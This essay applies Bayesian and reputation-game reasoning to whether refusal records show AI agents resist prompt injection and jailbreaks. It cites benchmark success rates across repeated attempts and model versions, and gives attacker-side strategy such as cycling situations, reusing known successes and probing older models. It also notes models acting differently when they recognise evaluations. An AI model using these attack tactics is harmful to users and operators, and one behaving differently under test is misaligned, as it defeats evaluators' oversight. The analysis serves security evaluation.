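A fixed agent would refuse sixty times in a row with probability 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%, and an unfixed one with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. By Bayes' rule, sixty refusals in a row raise the probability that the agent is fixed from 50% to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.046), or about 95%.

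Each refusal multiplies the odds that the agent has been fixed by only 1.05, because even the unfixed agent nearly always refused. In the model of a government rebuilding its reputation, one refusal could roughly double p. A concession is fifty times as likely from the unfixed agent as from the fixed one. If the sixty-first attempt succeeded, the probability of a fix would fall from 95% to about 29%, and the agent would need 78 more refusals to get back to 95%. The loss would be permanent in Kreps and Wilson's model, but the agent can recover here because even a fixed agent concedes occasionally.

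The attacker's starting estimate also matters. An attacker who had seen several fixes fail might give the new one only a 10% chance of working. Sixty refusals would raise that to 69%, and about a hundred would raise it to 95%.

The update may also have helped, but not enough. Suppose the attacker considers concession rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1% equally likely. After sixty refusals, there is about a 3% chance that the rate is still 5%, but a 36% chance that it is 1%. A short run of refusals can therefore show that something has changed without showing that the agent is now safe to leave alone with an attacker.

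### When a low rate is still too high

A developer might run 300 tests and see no concessions. If the true rate were 1%, 300 straight refusals would occur only about 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would be excellent for a government facing one kidnapping a year, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against an AI system with that rate will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

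To be equally confident that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of success, the developer would need about 5,800 tests without a concession. The developer could also limit attempts by locking an attacker out after five refusals. If the system had a 1% chance of conceding to each attempt, that attacker would have a 4.9% chance of success, although someone who can open new accounts would get around the limit.

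These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance, whatever happened before. Gray Swan's benchmark shows how far that is from the truth. It covers 37 scenarios in which attackers try to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or send money. Anthropic reported these results in September 2026:

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
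|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The values in the last column are calculated from the first and are approximate because the published rates are rounded. Within 15 attempts, most of the other developers' models conceded 24% to 53% of the time, and the most resistant of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, conceded 9.2% of the time.

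Over longer series of attempts, the measured success rate falls much further below the rate expected if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63% after 100. With independent attempts, the rate after 100 would have been 99%. Some situations probably resist almost every attack while others are easy, so an attacker who has failed fifty times is most likely facing a hard one.

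Conceding in few situations protects an agent only if attackers keep trying the same situation. If an agent always concedes in one of 100 situations and never in the others, an attacker who picks one at random and keeps trying it has a 1% chance of ever succeeding. But an attacker who tries a new situation each time will find the weak one within 100 attempts, and anyone they tell can then succeed every time.

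An average success rate can hide how useful past concessions are to an attacker. 0DIN's *claude-fable-5* lists 33 successes in 5,049 probes of that model, or 0.65%. An attacker without these results would need about 150 probes per success, while one who had seen them could start with the 33 that worked.

### Announcements, published results and outside tests

Many attackers can test a developer's claimed improvement within minutes, so a false announcement would deter them only briefly. Even an honest one may do little except save them the trouble of testing.

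Announcements also tend to be narrower than they sound. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak. The model came back with a new filter that blocked the technique in "over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That is a large improvement, but a failure rate just under 1% would still give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and the figure doesn't cover techniques that nobody has found yet.

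A model can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced that the new model resisted prompt injection better than Opus 5 did. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but adds that without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to its coding and computer agents at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so the two changes may be connected. An attacker posing as a user would learn more from the low refusal rate than from the prompt injection results.

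Published results are more useful than announcements when they give success rates by situation and number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. An attacker could not have predicted from that result how the model would do when operating a computer through its graphical interface. There, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

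Developers don't all publish this much. In the spring 2026 reports that VentureBeat compared, Anthropic gave success rates per attempt and per scenario for its browser agent. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported tests of one type of connection to outside services, using attacks the company already knew. Readers can't tell from these results which company's model was harder to attack.

Even detailed results depend on the attacker. An earlier version of Gray Swan's coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, and a stronger version succeeded in 90.93% against the same model. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as much more powerful than a realistic one, because it trained on the test scenarios. Still, the lower figure reflected the particular attacker as much as Opus 5. It also didn't show how widespread the weakness was, since the weaker attacker had succeeded at least once in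 27 of the 40 scenarios.

The broader benchmark shows a smaller change of this kind. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put the attacks' success rate against Opus 5 at 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, more than a third of the total. The July article also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even a random sample of that size from everything a browser agent might meet could not have ruled out a rate of 2%. In September, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of a different set of 110 scenarios with its safeguards off, and in none with them on.

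The record can also contain mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that some tests it had labelled as running without extended reasoning had used it, and Anthropic corrected the results. An attacker relying on the older reports would have had the wrong figures for that setting.

Outside testers have less reason than a developer to make a model look good, but the value of their evidence depends on what they tested. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 names METR among its external evaluators. METR (2026) examined whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research, and states that its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR's involvement is therefore not evidence that Opus 5.5 refuses anything.

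SecureBio's test is much stronger evidence, because SecureBio found a specific failure and then retested the same requests. Security vendors have the opposite incentive from developers, since they gain customers by finding weaknesses. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim is partly an advertisement, but one confirmed success is enough to show that attacks can succeed even when other tests record none.

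A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this recognition had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

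If models are more careful when they are being tested, their refusals in tests are weaker evidence that they have been fixed. Suppose the unfixed agent in the earlier example concedes to 5% of real attempts but only 0.5% of test attempts. Sixty refusals in the test would then raise the probability that the agent has been fixed from 50% to only 56%. This is less of a problem for an attacker than for an evaluator, because the attacker can experiment on the system in actual use.

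### Whether retraining makes a clean break

A developer can arguably break with the past more completely than any government can. In the replacement models, observers have to guess whether a government's type has changed, but when an AI system is updated on a known date, everybody knows that something is different. The developer can also run thousands of tests beforehand without harming anyone, while a government would have to risk sixty hostages to build a record of sixty refusals.

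Anthropic's results partly support this. Under Gray Swan's stronger attacker, some attacks succeeded against Fable 5 itself, but none did against Fable 5.1 itself. An attacker who expected Fable 5.1 to behave like Fable 5 would have wasted a lot of effort.

But old and new models often share training data and methods, so they can share weaknesses too. For its browser test, Anthropic developed attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on later models. With safeguards off, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 6.04% against Fable 5. The 11 old jailbreaks that 0DIN found working on Fable 5 had also survived at least one new release. A concession by the previous model therefore gives an attacker a reason to try the same thing on the new one, though it may be much less likely to work, given the fall from 130 to 11.

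Old versions also stay in use. Of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1, 20 came when Opus 4.8 was answering. Filters meant to prevent misuse had switched those sessions to Opus 4.8, which was easier to deceive. Customers who postpone an update also keep older versions running, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

A new release can also lose some of its predecessor's good behavior. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests to which GPT-6 Astra had been more resistant. SecureBio caught this because it reused an earlier test. If the change had affected a situation that nobody had thought to test, neither OpenAI nor an attacker studying GPT-6 Astra's record would have expected it. Retraining makes an agent's past concessions weaker evidence of what it will do next, and it can do the same to its past refusals.

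The March payment mainly gives the attacker in July a reason to send a test demand. The demand may well succeed if the agent still runs on the old model or passes difficult messages to it. If a new model answers and refuses, the attacker has lost almost nothing and learned a little about how it responds to threats. The attacker can then try again, unless the company has made further attempts harder or riskier.
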